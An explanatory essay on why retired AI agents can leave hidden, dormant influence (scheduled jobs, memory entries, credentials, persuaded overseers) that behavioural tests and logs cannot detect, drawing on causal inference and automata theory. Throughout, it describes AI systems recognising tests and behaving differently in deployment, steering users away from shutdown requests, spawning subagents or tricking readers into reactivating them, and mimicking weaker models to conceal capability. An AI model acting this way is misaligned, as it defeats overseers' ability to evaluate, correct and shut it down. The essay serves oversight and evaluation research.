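# Hidden retained influence in AI systems that behave alike

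## What it means for an AI agent's influence to end

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that acts on other systems with little step-by-step direction, for example by sending email, placing orders, editing files and starting other programs. Organisations retire agents much as they retire other software, by stopping the process and perhaps deleting the model or withdrawing its passwords. The agent's earlier actions can still take effect afterwards. Retained influence is the capacity of a stopped or retired agent's past activity to change future events that are not yet settled. It is hidden when the agent's record and test results look exactly as they would if the agent had left nothing behind.

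An AI agent's influence can persist without ill intent. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that one ordinary task can create remote subtasks, queue entries, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials, any of which may outlast the process that started it.

### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a company runs two purchasing agents, A and B, and retires both on day 0. For months they bought the same goods from the same suppliers. Their logs match, and they gave the same outputs on every test. Agent A left nothing that will act later, but agent B left a scheduled job on a company server that will place an order on day 90. The job is in a part of the system that the logs do not cover, and until it runs, anyone who watches the purchasing system will see no difference between the two agents.

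The job is a carrier, which is something that stores retained influence and can pass it on. A trigger is the condition under which a dormant carrier acts. This job's trigger is a date, but other carriers have triggers such as a particular input or an event in the surrounding system.

People have left such jobs behind too. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, lost the position on 24 October 2008. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, in *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010), Makwana transmitted a script that same day and set it to run 99 days later, on 31 January 2009. It was designed to spread through the company's network and destroy all the data. Five days later, a senior engineer found it embedded in a routine program. The case does not fully match agent B's, because once investigators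 had a reason to look, they found traces of the script in computer logs and on Makwana's laptop.

### A difference in events that are still open

The definition of retained influence borrows from a philosophical account of causation. On David Lewis's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out, a cause is something that makes a difference to what happens. For two separate events that both occurred, the later one depends causally on the earlier one if it would not have occurred without it. Lewis added a version for a world with chance in it, where the later event need only have been much less likely. Applied to a retired agent, the account gives a comparison between two futures. In one, everything the agent left stays where it is. In the other, somebody takes it all away on day 0. The agent retains influence over a future event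 Y if

P(Y | do(L = in place)) ≠ P(Y | do(L = removed)).

L stands for the agent's leftovers, and "do" means that someone sets L from outside rather than observing its value. Y is the event that this job places an order on day 90. For agent B, the left-hand probability is close to 1 and the right-hand one is 0. For agent A, the two are equal. If a carrier depends on a trigger that may never come, the comparison has to assume that the trigger does come, because influence is a capacity that the carrier has even before then.

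The comparison holds the past fixed and considers only what follows from day 0 onwards. Lewis excluded "backtracking", such as reasoning that if the job is not there, agent B must have been a different agent with different logs. Leftovers can also be absences. Lewis later extended the account to cases such as a gardener's failure to water the plants. Similarly, if an agent deleted an approval rule, the missing rule is a leftover, and removing it means putting the rule back.

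Everything an agent leaves behind also has to be removed together. Suppose agent B left two jobs, and the backup places the order only if the main job has not. If an operator deletes only one of them, the other still places an order on day 90. An operator who removes one suspicious job in a trial copy of the system and still sees an order go out therefore can't conclude that the job was harmless. Philosophers call this structure preemption. In the standard example, one assassin holds fire on seeing another pull the trigger, and the victim would have died even if only one of them had been there.

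The definition excludes finished effects. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in agent software, draws the line at the "commit point", after which the software tool cannot take an action back by itself, for example because it has handed off an email for delivery or captured a payment. The paper that agent B bought last spring has already arrived, and no deletion on day 0 can undo the purchase. A finished act can still lead to an open one. Signing a supply contract is a finished act, but the contract's renewal next year is open and may depend on that signature.

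Work that someone else independently authorises is also excluded. Zhu and Wang describe a shared remote worker that operates under two separate grants of authority, only one of which is due for retirement. Destroying the worker would stop legitimate work, but leaving it untouched could let the retired authority continue to operate under the valid grant. They let the work continue only after it is explicitly reattached to the remaining grant, as part of a property they call root-scoped quiescence. In the purchasing example, a finance manager might review agent B's day-90 order and reschedule it on the manager's own authority. The order then no longer counts against agent B, provided that the manager's judgement is independent. If agent B spent its last month persuading the manager that the order was necessary, the manager's belief is itself a carrier of agent B's influence, so the authorisation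 does not exclude the order.

### Watching and intervening

A test regime is the set of inputs, conditions and measurements that an evaluator uses. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent under a test regime if they produce the same distribution of observations within it, though they may differ outside it. Agents A and B are behaviourally equivalent under a regime that consists of their logs, their outputs and the calendar up to day 0.

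Evaluators with black-box access to a model see only its inputs and outputs. Those with white-box access also see its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activations as it runs. White-box access helps with some carriers, but it doesn't help with agent B because the job sits on a server, and even a perfect reading of agent B's weights after day 0 might not reveal it.

The more important contrast is between observing a variable and intervening on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as a process that sets a variable by overriding its usual causes, without changing how the rest of the system works. On a gas grill, for example, the flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, they set the flame regardless of both, and whatever happens to the meat afterwards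 is an effect of the flame.

Observation can suggest a causal link that intervention shows to be absent. In another of the entry's examples, eating bananas is correlated with migraines because a common cause produces both, yet the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether someone makes the person eat a banana or prevents it. Dormant carriers usually produce the opposite error. The trigger never varies during the tests, so an observer sees no link, even though intervening would expose one.

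In a criminal case in Ohio, ending a software developer's access triggered the damage. Davis Lu wrote code that would lock every user out of an employer's network if Lu's own account in the company directory was disabled. The U.S. Department of Justice reports in *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025) that the code activated on 9 September 2019, when the company placed Lu on leave, and affected thousands of users. Lu had already sabotaged the systems in more visible ways, but months of watching the kill switch while the account was active would have revealed no effect. An AI agent's hidden influence could also be triggered by the agent's retirement, and tests run before then would not activate it unless the evaluator deliberately created the trigger condition.

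*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a formal study of when an AI system is under its overseer's control, distinguishes an agent that would shut down if asked from one that merely never disobeys in practice. It writes H = 0 for a human request to shut down and S = 0 for the system having shut down. An agent is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that shutdown is certain to follow a request, however the request comes about. A weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", requires only that P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, meaning that the agent never keeps running after a request in normal operation. An agent that would ignore a request still meets this condition if the human never makes one. For example, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations may be able to steer the user away from ever asking it to shut down, which would leave no disobedience on its record.

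### Switching off an agent and aborting its plan

An agent that stops when told to may still leave its plan running. In *Abortable plans* (2016), Yudkowsky imagines an AI told to paint a car pink. It begins by building nanomachines, microscopic devices that copy themselves and will do the painting. When somebody presses the shutdown button, the AI suspends itself to disk and takes no further action, but the nanomachines it has already made may carry on.

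With an abort button, the AI would instead have designed the nanomachines from the start so that an abort instruction could, at any time, make all of them, including copies, quietly destroy themselves with minimal further action by the AI. The half-finished plan and the abort procedure together should have very little impact on the world. Abortability therefore depends on how the agent planned beforehand. If the agent never provided for it, an operator cannot add it on day 0 and can only hunt for the leftovers one by one. If agent B had kept its scheduled jobs in a register with a working cancellation command for each, its plan would have been abortable in roughly this sense, although someone would still have to trust that the register was complete.

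Giving an AI the goal of being shut down would not ensure that its influence ends either. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines a proposal to make shutdown an AI's primary goal, as a failsafe in case it turns out more capable than its makers expected. One difficulty is that such an AI might first "spin off" other powerful AI systems, for instance to make sure that its own shutdown had succeeded. Conitzer therefore requires that the shutdown be graceful and quick, with little effect on the world along the way. This requirement is hard to write into an objective because it is hard to specify anything precisely to an AI.

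Conitzer also considers sealing an AI off completely and shutting it down before anyone opens the sealed environment to read its work. Even this does not guarantee safety, because the AI may have designed the work to trick readers into reactivating it outside. Its influence would then persist in a document that has no effect until a person believes it.

Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have also shut down. They separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent may decide to comply but be unable to if it earlier created subagents that will not stop. This standard is stricter than most uses of the word "shutdown", but it is still not strict enough to cover agent B's scheduled job, which is hardly an agent.

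### The objection that the same behaviour means no difference

A sceptic may find this concern overblown, arguing that two systems that behave the same way are the same for every practical purpose and that any hidden difference between them is only metaphysical.

If agents A and B would behave identically under every possible intervention, on every date, with every input and after every deletion, then neither would retain more influence than the other, because retained influence consists only of what would happen in such cases. What remains of the two agents might still differ physically. For example, agent B's server could hold a job file so corrupted that no program will ever run it. Under the definition above, that file would not count as retained influence, because removing it changes nothing.

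Agents A and B agree under the tests that the company ran, but not under every possible intervention. On day 90 they will act differently, and anyone reading the order book will be able to see it. This is a behavioural difference, as the sceptic requires, but it lies outside the tested conditions. Because the tests don't cover all possible conditions, they raise a question of identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence rules out every rival hypothesis or is consistent with both "agent A" and "agent B".

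A sceptic can reasonably make the narrower claim that only conditions that will occur deserve attention. Applying it requires a forecast of which conditions will occur, and identical test results do not provide one. Day 90 will certainly arrive, and a departing developer's account will certainly be disabled.

If every possible intervention counts, agent A retains influence too, because almost everything leaves traces. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the debate over Lewis's theory, Gretta cracks an egg at 8.00, and by 8.02 there is an egg in the pan, a shell in the bin, raw egg on her fingers and a memory of having cracked it. Similarly, agent A's logs are still on a disk, and an auditor who opens them on day 100 will write a different report from one who finds the disk blank. "Agent A left nothing" is shorthand for "agent A left nothing that will change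 the company's purchases". A claim that an agent's influence has ended is nearly always false unless it specifies which future events it covers, over what period, and how large a difference would matter.

### What a carrier needs in order to act

A carrier has an effect only when something else runs, reads or honours it, and this dependence determines which steps of a retirement will disable it. Zhu and Wang, who focus on authority, list carriers such as child processes, sessions, timers, webhooks (automatic calls from one service to another when an event occurs) and reservations. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds places where an agent's learning accumulates, including memory summaries, retrieval indices, skills and cached plans.

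Some of these need a model, but it doesn't have to be the one that wrote them. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for attacks that persist across sessions, traces a malicious rule from the memory stored in one session to the final setting in a later one. If a successor agent inherits agent B's memory store, deleting agent B's model does not remove the rule.

Other forms of influence need only a machine that is still running or that still recognises the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from removing its identity, because revoking the session may leave the agent's registration and its trust relationships with other systems in place. In *Decommission*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to shut down an agent's processes, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose the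 tools, logs and resources unique to it. These steps are sensible, but they would cover agent B's job only if somebody knew which agent it belonged to.

An AI agent's influence on people's beliefs and habits is harder to undo, and the evidence about it is more limited. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations go on using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal best practice. One of the paper's cases is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, but Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so its lasting influence there is inferred. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which 80 AI agents with an opposing view were added to a population and then withdrawn. Opinion settled 1% above the human-only baseline when the agents were withdrawn at step 10, and 5.5%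 above it when they were withdrawn at step 30. The people were simulated too, so these figures describe a model of peer influence, and the effect on real overseers may be larger or smaller.

| Carrier | Typical trigger | What it needs in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights with a dormant response | A particular input | A model: someone must run those weights or a copy |
| Memory entry, summary or skill file | A later session retrieves it | A model, possibly a different one |
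| Scheduled job, queue entry or webhook | A date or an event | A machine |
| Credential or leftover registration | Someone or something presents it | A machine to accept it, and a model, machine or person to use it |
| Subagent or delegated task | Often none, as it is already running | A model and a machine |
| Contract or standing order | A due date or a renewal | A person or institution to honour it, sometimes only a payment machine |
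| Report or other finished work | Someone reads or runs it | A person, or a model or machine that takes it as input |
| Overseer's belief or office routine | The next relevant decision | A person |

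## Why the observed record cannot tell two such systems apart

The company's record fits agents A and B equally well, so the company cannot tell from it which one left a job behind. The condition that would expose a carrier may never have occurred while anyone was watching. Or everything relevant may have occurred many times, but with a common cause that obscures which events caused which. Waiting long enough will expose a dormant job, but it may not resolve a confounded record.

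### A trigger that never occurs

Write M = 1 if agent B left a job on the server and M = 0 if it did not. Let C = 1 on a day when the job's trigger condition holds, and Y = 1 if an order goes out that nobody authorised. Then

Y = C · M.

Until day 90, C is 0, so Y is 0 whatever M is. A day without an order therefore has probability 1 whether or not the job exists. The likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the probabilities in these two cases, measures how far an observation favours one hypothesis over the other. Here it is 1, so the observation favours neither. The ratio would still be 1 after a thousand such days, and a more detailed log of Y would not change it.

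Bayes' rule puts a figure on this. Suppose the company starts with a 2% suspicion that an agent left a job for day 90. After 30 days without an order,

P(job | 30 clean days) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.02.

The month of watching has changed nothing. Now suppose instead that a job, if there is one, could fire with equal chance on any of the 90 days. It would then stay silent for the first 30 with probability 60/90, and

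P(job | 30 clean days) = (0.02 × 2/3) / (0.02 × 2/3 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.013.

The same 30 days now lower the suspicion to about 1.3%, but only because of an assumption about the trigger that can't be checked using those 30 days. The drop is also less reassuring than it looks, because the chance of an order on day 31 is still about 0.022%, as it was at the start, even though a third of the possible dates have passed.

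If an evaluator gives the two assumptions equal weight, the suspicion falls to about 1.7% after the clean month. The day-90 version's share of that suspicion rises from half to 60%, because clean days shift suspicion towards triggers they could not have tested. The number of tests needed to bring the suspicion down to an acceptable level depends on how often the trigger comes up.

### An overseer who agrees with the agent

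A confounded record can be full of activity. Suppose that agent B spent a year advising a manager on which supply contracts to renew, and that the two agreed nine times out of ten:

| | Agent recommends renewing | Agent recommends dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Manager renews | 45% | 5% |
| Manager drops | 5% | 45% |

An auditor wants to know whether the manager's judgement now carries the agent's influence. Perhaps it does, and the manager's decision Y followed the agent's recommendation X 90% of the time, even though X was effectively random. Or perhaps the manager ignored the agent, and both relied on the same quality reports. The agent always recommended what the report supported, and the manager followed the report 90% of the time. If the reports support renewal half the time, both explanations predict the same joint frequencies of X and Y. The auditor therefore cannot tell them apart using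 any statistic computed from X and Y, even with millions of decisions.

The stories part ways when somebody sets X from outside, for instance by overwriting the agent's recommendation at random before the manager sees it:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 if the manager follows the agent,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 if the manager follows the reports.

Once the agent has retired, nobody can run this test on its past advice. An auditor who also has the quality reports can learn more, but only if the agent sometimes departed from them, by comparing decisions in which the report was the same and the advice differed. This comparison assumes that the agent and the manager shared no other source, such as an unrecorded conversation with the supplier.

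Confounding can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looked good because doctors mostly gave it to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Similarly, a manager and an agent might often agree even though the agent's advice, by itself, made the manager less likely to choose what the agent recommended.

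### The causal hierarchy theorem

The silent job and the agreeing manager are examples of a general result. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers. "Seeing" is observing X, and "doing" is setting it. "Imagining" is asking whether, given what did happen, Y would still have happened if X had been different. They represent a system as a structural causal model, which consists of one mechanism for each variable and a probability distribution over outside factors. A complete model can be used to answer questions on all three layers, but an evaluator usually has data from one layer and cannot see the mechanisms.

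The causal hierarchy theorem states, roughly, that data from one layer almost never settle questions about a higher one. Here "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one in which a lower layer determines a higher one. For the step from seeing to doing, Bareinboim and colleagues state that every model, without exception, has a counterpart that generates the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More data or computing power would not change this.

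One of their constructions is close to the problem of hidden influence. It uses two fair coins that nobody can see. In one model, the first coin decides whether a patient receives a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the rival model, patients receive the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows 1. Treated patients also recover if their first coin shows 0 and their second shows 1, but this rule ordinarily never operates because patients whose coins differ aren't treated. Both models yield each combination of treatment and recovery 25% of the time, so an observer would conclude that treatment and recovery are unrelated. If someone treats everybody, 50% recover in the first model and 75% in the rival.

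This case is harder than that of agent B's job, which went unnoticed because C never varied. Here treatment and recovery both vary, and the record includes every combination, but it still contains no evidence of the dormant rule. An evaluator who has seen each variable take each of its values may therefore not have seen what the system can do.

Training a large neural network on the company's logs and deleting the job in that simulation would not solve the problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that the theorem still holds for networks expressive enough to represent the true mechanisms perfectly. Many such networks fit the same observations but predict different results for interventions, and there is no reason to expect that training on observations will produce the right network.

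Causal inference can still answer many questions about interventions from observations when an investigator adds assumptions about the mechanisms, often as a diagram of which variables affect which. The conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. In the purchasing case, an investigator might assume that nothing on the company's network can place an order except through one approval service.

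Randomised experiments can also miss influence on individual decisions, as an example adapted from Ibeling and Icard (2021), *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, shows. Suppose agent B writes a farewell memo recommending whether to renew a supplier's contract, and half of the company's managers do what it recommends while half do the opposite. A trial that randomises the recommendation finds 50% renewals either way, yet every manager would have decided differently if the memo had recommended the opposite. Under the definition of retained influence as a difference in probabilities, the memo has no influence on the overall renewal rate but complete influence on each manager. The trial cannot reveal this individual influence because no one can put the same manager through the same decision twice. Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption that would generally justify inferring such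 individual effects from experimental results is itself statistically unverifiable.

### Predicting an agent that acts for reasons

Agents have goals, which might make them more predictable than an arbitrary mechanism. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much this helps in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, using assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the AI has an internal model of the world and always picks the decision this model rates highest, and that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the environment where the observer has watched it. The open question is how the AI will act after an intervention changes that environment.

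In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also matters. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment works in the current population. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the observed data, 40% of patients already have that level. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The observer has no data on how the other 60% would respond at that level.

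That is enough to derive what the AI might believe. If everyone's blood pressure were at the new level, treatment 1 would succeed for at least 40% of patients and at most 100%, depending on what happens to the unobserved majority. Treatment 0 would succeed for at least 20% and at most 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two world models within these ranges that both reproduce the observed data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI picks treatment 1. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so it picks treatment 0.

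Each bound is the worst case for one treatment minus the best case for the other. The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both bounds are negative, the observer cannot rule out either choice. The data still narrow the possibilities, because without them both bounds would be −1.

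An observer can rule out a decision when its best case is worse than some alternative's worst case. This is more likely when the new condition was already common in the data. Suppose 90% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure level. If 80% of all patients had that level and did well on treatment 1, and only 30% had it and did well on treatment 0, then after the intervention treatment 1 would succeed for at least 80% and treatment 0 for at most 40%. The observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Grounding in several environments further narrows the ranges of possible success rates.

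Relaxing the assumptions loosens the bounds. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the real frequencies (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions), the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with the intended goal at least 90% of the time when the outcome is good, they are −0.64 and −0.82. Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out if the AI learns of an unspecified change in the environment.

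For hidden influence, the important quantity is how often the new condition appeared in the data. As that share shrinks towards zero, both bounds approach −1. If the observer has never seen the trigger, the share is zero, and even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal is unpredictable. The observer of a retired agent usually knows even less, because a scheduled job or a stored memory need not reflect any goal that the agent showed in its work.

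### Systems that can recognise a test

Agent B's job would do the same thing whether or not anyone was testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead considers systems whose behaviour depends on a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the phrasing of the instructions that precede a user's message. Such a system does not need self-awareness, because any regular difference between test conditions and ordinary use can serve as the signal.

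The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of interaction histories, that some possible systems respond to the signal, and that two possible systems behave identically on every tested history but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to the tested histories can determine which of the two systems the evaluator has.

The proof takes only a few lines and depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would hold even for systems that cannot recognise a test, provided that the test is finite. But the ability to recognise tests gives a reason to expect such pairs in practice. It also means that a larger test may not separate them, since the added questions tend to look like test questions too.

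Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 simulated episodes each, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time under test conditions and the other version 0.008%. In ordinary use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the other version 48.4%.

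The demonstration on a real language model used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Santos-Grueiro trained it on pairs of examples that shared a user prompt and differed only in the opening instructions. The model was to output a label meaning "refuse" when the instructions announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when they announced deployment. On prompts it had not seen in training, it gave the right label 100% of the time in both settings. An evaluator who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen the model refuse every time.

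Santos-Grueiro then reworded the opening instructions while keeping their meaning. Across 2,880 reworded cases, half meant as evaluation and half as deployment, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. In two thirds of the cases it produced no valid label. The 960 valid labels were right 47.8% of the time, which is close to chance because the model answered "refuse" in all but one of them. The 1,440 prompts meant to signal deployment produced that single "comply".

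That single case is the most worrying figure for anyone looking for a dormant response. The second behaviour was fully present in the weights and appeared every time the exact training phrase was used, yet a tester who knew roughly what the trigger meant and tried more than a thousand rewordings of it would have seen the behaviour only once. It is less clear how much this tells us about other models, because Santos-Grueiro built the behaviour in deliberately, trained the model only briefly and restricted it to two labels. The experiment proves that such a model can exist but gives no estimate of how common such models are.

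Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. If its inputs carry I units of information about whether it is being tested (mutual information, in natural-log units), the total variation distance between the two behaviours is at most √(2I), or about 0.14 when I = 0.01. Making tests resemble ordinary use therefore helps evaluators somewhat. But the bound offers little protection against a rare trigger, because a response to one input in a million hardly changes the overall distribution. A job scheduled for day 90 can use the server's clock to distinguish that day from the test period perfectly.

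### Distinctions that a model does not show

Suppose the company keeps running agent B's model under a new name and wants to certify that the model does not react to a certain code on invoices. An evaluator sends it pairs of invoices that differ only in the code. If the replies differ, the model can evidently tell the invoices apart. If the replies are the same, the model may be unable to tell the invoices apart, or it may detect the difference and reply the same way anyway.

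*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) turns this asymmetry into a theory. Each agent divides its possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and its output depends only on which group an input falls into. One agent is sharper than another if it draws every distinction the other draws, and more. A sharper agent can always behave like a coarser one by lumping inputs together, but the coarser one cannot do the reverse, because it must give the same reply to inputs that look the same to it. An evaluator who can tell two such inputs apart and requires different replies will catch it on one of them.

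Behavioural testing can show that a model draws a distinction, but it cannot show that the model draws none unless the model cooperates. Mahran proves that if a model exactly copies the behaviour of a weaker one, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell the two apart, however skilled the evaluator or hard the questions. Under exhaustive testing, a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment flags genuinely weak models, which cannot help failing, and misses a capable model that presents itself as the evaluator's equal.

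The theory shows that a suitable way of imitating the weaker model exists, but not that a real model could find or compute it. It also assumes that a model carries nothing over from one test to the next, so the proofs don't cover an agent that writes to a memory file between sessions.

Mahran also shows that a new monitor helps only if it can distinguish two situations that none of the existing monitors can. A second reviewer of agent B's purchase log would add nothing, because both reviewers would see the same blank month. A list of the server's scheduled jobs would distinguish A from B. But if agent B could edit that list, the list would help only where a source outside the agent's control contradicted it. The same reasoning applies to tools that read a model's internal activations. If such a tool can give the same reading for two different internal states, matching readings do not show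 that the states are the same.

### Why no single log can establish noninterference

The company would like to certify what computer security calls noninterference, the property that what one party does makes no difference to what another party observes. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. In their setting, removing the commands of users with access to secrets must not change what other users see. For a retired agent, the corresponding requirement is that removing everything it left behind would not change the purchases the company sees after day 0.

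Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why noninterference differs in kind from an ordinary rule. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" can be checked against one run of the system, because the run either contains such a write or doesn't. They call this a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. Noninterference relates runs to each other. A run is acceptable only if the system also has a matching run, without the first party's commands, in which the second party sees the same things. They call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

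The company has a log of only one year. It can't compare this with a log of the same year without agent B's leftovers, because that year never happened. Their paper gives a small example of how little can be learned from one run. One system randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Another always outputs the secret bit. Only in the first system is the set of possible outputs independent of the secret. But if the secret is 1 and the log shows a 1, either system could have produced it.

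Clarkson and Schneider discuss a related property, observational determinism, which requires runs that start out looking the same to an outsider to keep looking the same. Two runs that start alike and then diverge are enough to show a violation, but only an observer who can reset the system and run it again can obtain such a pair. To establish the property, the observer would have to cover every pair of runs, which in practice means proving something about the code. One method is to run the program alongside a renamed copy of itself and prove that the two never diverge in what outsiders can see.

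Random choices make the problem harder. A version of noninterference designed for systems that make them requires that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. No finite collection of partial runs can show that a system violates this requirement, because the missing run might still turn up later. An AI agent that samples its replies at random is such a system, unless the evaluator also controls the source of randomness.

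### What behavioural tests still establish

Behavioural tests are still good for finding violations. If agent B's old model reacts to the invoice code, one pair of invoices is enough to prove it, whatever we assume about hidden mechanisms. Santos-Grueiro accepts that well-designed tests can uncover specific failures and bound how often a system misbehaves under the tested conditions.

Such a bound is useful when an operator can keep the system within those conditions. In the lava simulation, the reckless agent was safe wherever guardrails surrounded the bridge, so an operator who could guarantee guardrails everywhere would have had good reason to rely on the test. Operators can prevent some triggers, such as an input that a filter can block, but the company cannot prevent day 90 from arriving.

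It can, however, set the clock on a trial copy of the server to day 90 and see whether an order goes out. If the copy includes the job, this one run separates agent A from agent B, which watching before day 90 could not do. An evaluator who can set only some of the relevant variables may still face rival explanations that predict the same result for every available intervention.

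## How much testing a hidden state can outlast

Setting the clock to day 90 works because the company already suspects a date. An evaluator with no such suspicion can still send the system any sequence of inputs and compare its replies with a clean system's. How long this takes without looking inside the system is an old question in the theory of finite-state machines.

A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of states. It has a finite set of inputs, a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and a rule that determines the output. The company's server is a huge finite-state machine. Its state is everything it stores, including files, scheduled jobs and the clock reading, and its inputs are requests and ticks of the clock. The server is the same machine whether it holds agent A's leftovers or agent B's, but its state differs, and the evaluator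 wants to know which state it is in.

### Moore's experiments

The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in 1956. In a Moore experiment, someone feeds a machine a sequence of inputs, writes down the outputs and tries to work out which state the machine started in (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, *Deterministic Automata*, 1996).

Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Calude and colleagues give a small example with two machines, one with two states and the other with one. Every state outputs 0 and never changes, so no experiment can tell the machines apart, even though their structures differ. Equivalent states need not worry the company, because they can't lead to different purchases. A server that holds only the corrupted job file is in a state equivalent to a clean server's.

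If two states are not equivalent, some input sequence separates them. In a machine with n states, a sequence of at most n inputs is enough, according to Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, a set of lecture slides. It might seem to follow that an evaluator who knows the whole table can always find the starting state. Moore showed otherwise with a machine that has four states and two inputs, here called a and b:

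| State | Output | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only state 4 outputs 1, so an evaluator who sees a 0 at the start has to work out whether the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Input a separates state 1 from state 2, because the next output is 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. Input b separates state 1 from state 3 in the same way, and either input separates state 2 from state 3. But a takes both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and from then on the machine behaves identically whichever of the two it started in. Similarly, b takes both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. Every experiment has to begin with a or b, and either one erases a difference that the other would have revealed.

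The difficulty disappears if the evaluator has two copies of the machine in the same state. The evaluator gives input *a* to one copy and input *b* to the other. The next outputs are 1 and 0 if the machine started in state 1, 0 and 0 if it started in state 2, and 1 and 1 if it started in state 3. *Computational universes* points out more generally that Moore's limit does not apply when a fresh copy is available for each experiment. For a server, a disk image from day 0 can supply the copies. A factory reset would not help, because it would erase the state the evaluator wants to identify.

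Moore's limit is also less serious for a retirement than it looks, because it concerns the machine's past, and what the machine does next depends only on its present state. After a single input a, the evaluator knows which state Moore's machine is in now. Outputs of 0 and then 1 mean state 4, two 0s mean state 1, and 1 followed by 0 means state 2. Yannakakis gives a more general result for machines that can get from any state to any other. It requires testers to know how many states the machine may have, which is the hard part. They can then run a test that, if the machine passes, shows that it matches its specification and which state it is in at the end, though they may still not know where it started.

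### The combination lock

Moore also introduced the combination lock, as Vaandrager and Melse mention in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024). Each correct input moves the lock forward by one state, and a wrong one sends it back. Its output stays the same until someone enters the whole combination. With d possible inputs and n states, a tester has to try up to d^(n−1) combinations. A lock with ten digits and four states takes up to 10³ = 1,000 tries.

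The search is long because a wrong guess rules out only that guess. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, the tester could find the digits one at a time in at most 30 tries. Without clicks, adapting each guess to earlier replies doesn't help. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a version of this for AI models whose triggers are scattered at random over a share ε of all possible inputs. However a tester chooses m queries, the chance that any of them hits a trigger is at most mε. A real model may give clues that shorten the search, for instance by replying oddly to an input close to its trigger.

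### Allowing for extra states

Conformance testing means checking a black box against a known specification. No finite set of tests can prove on its own that the box conforms because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out, the box may depart from the specification only after more inputs than the longest test contains. The tester therefore has to assume some limit on what could be wrong, usually a maximum number of states in the box.

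*Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) shows how to calculate, for any set of tests, a number of states at which a faulty box can pass them all. In its example, the specification has two states. The input sequences 0000 and 100 expose any faulty box with at most two states, but a faulty box with four can pass both.

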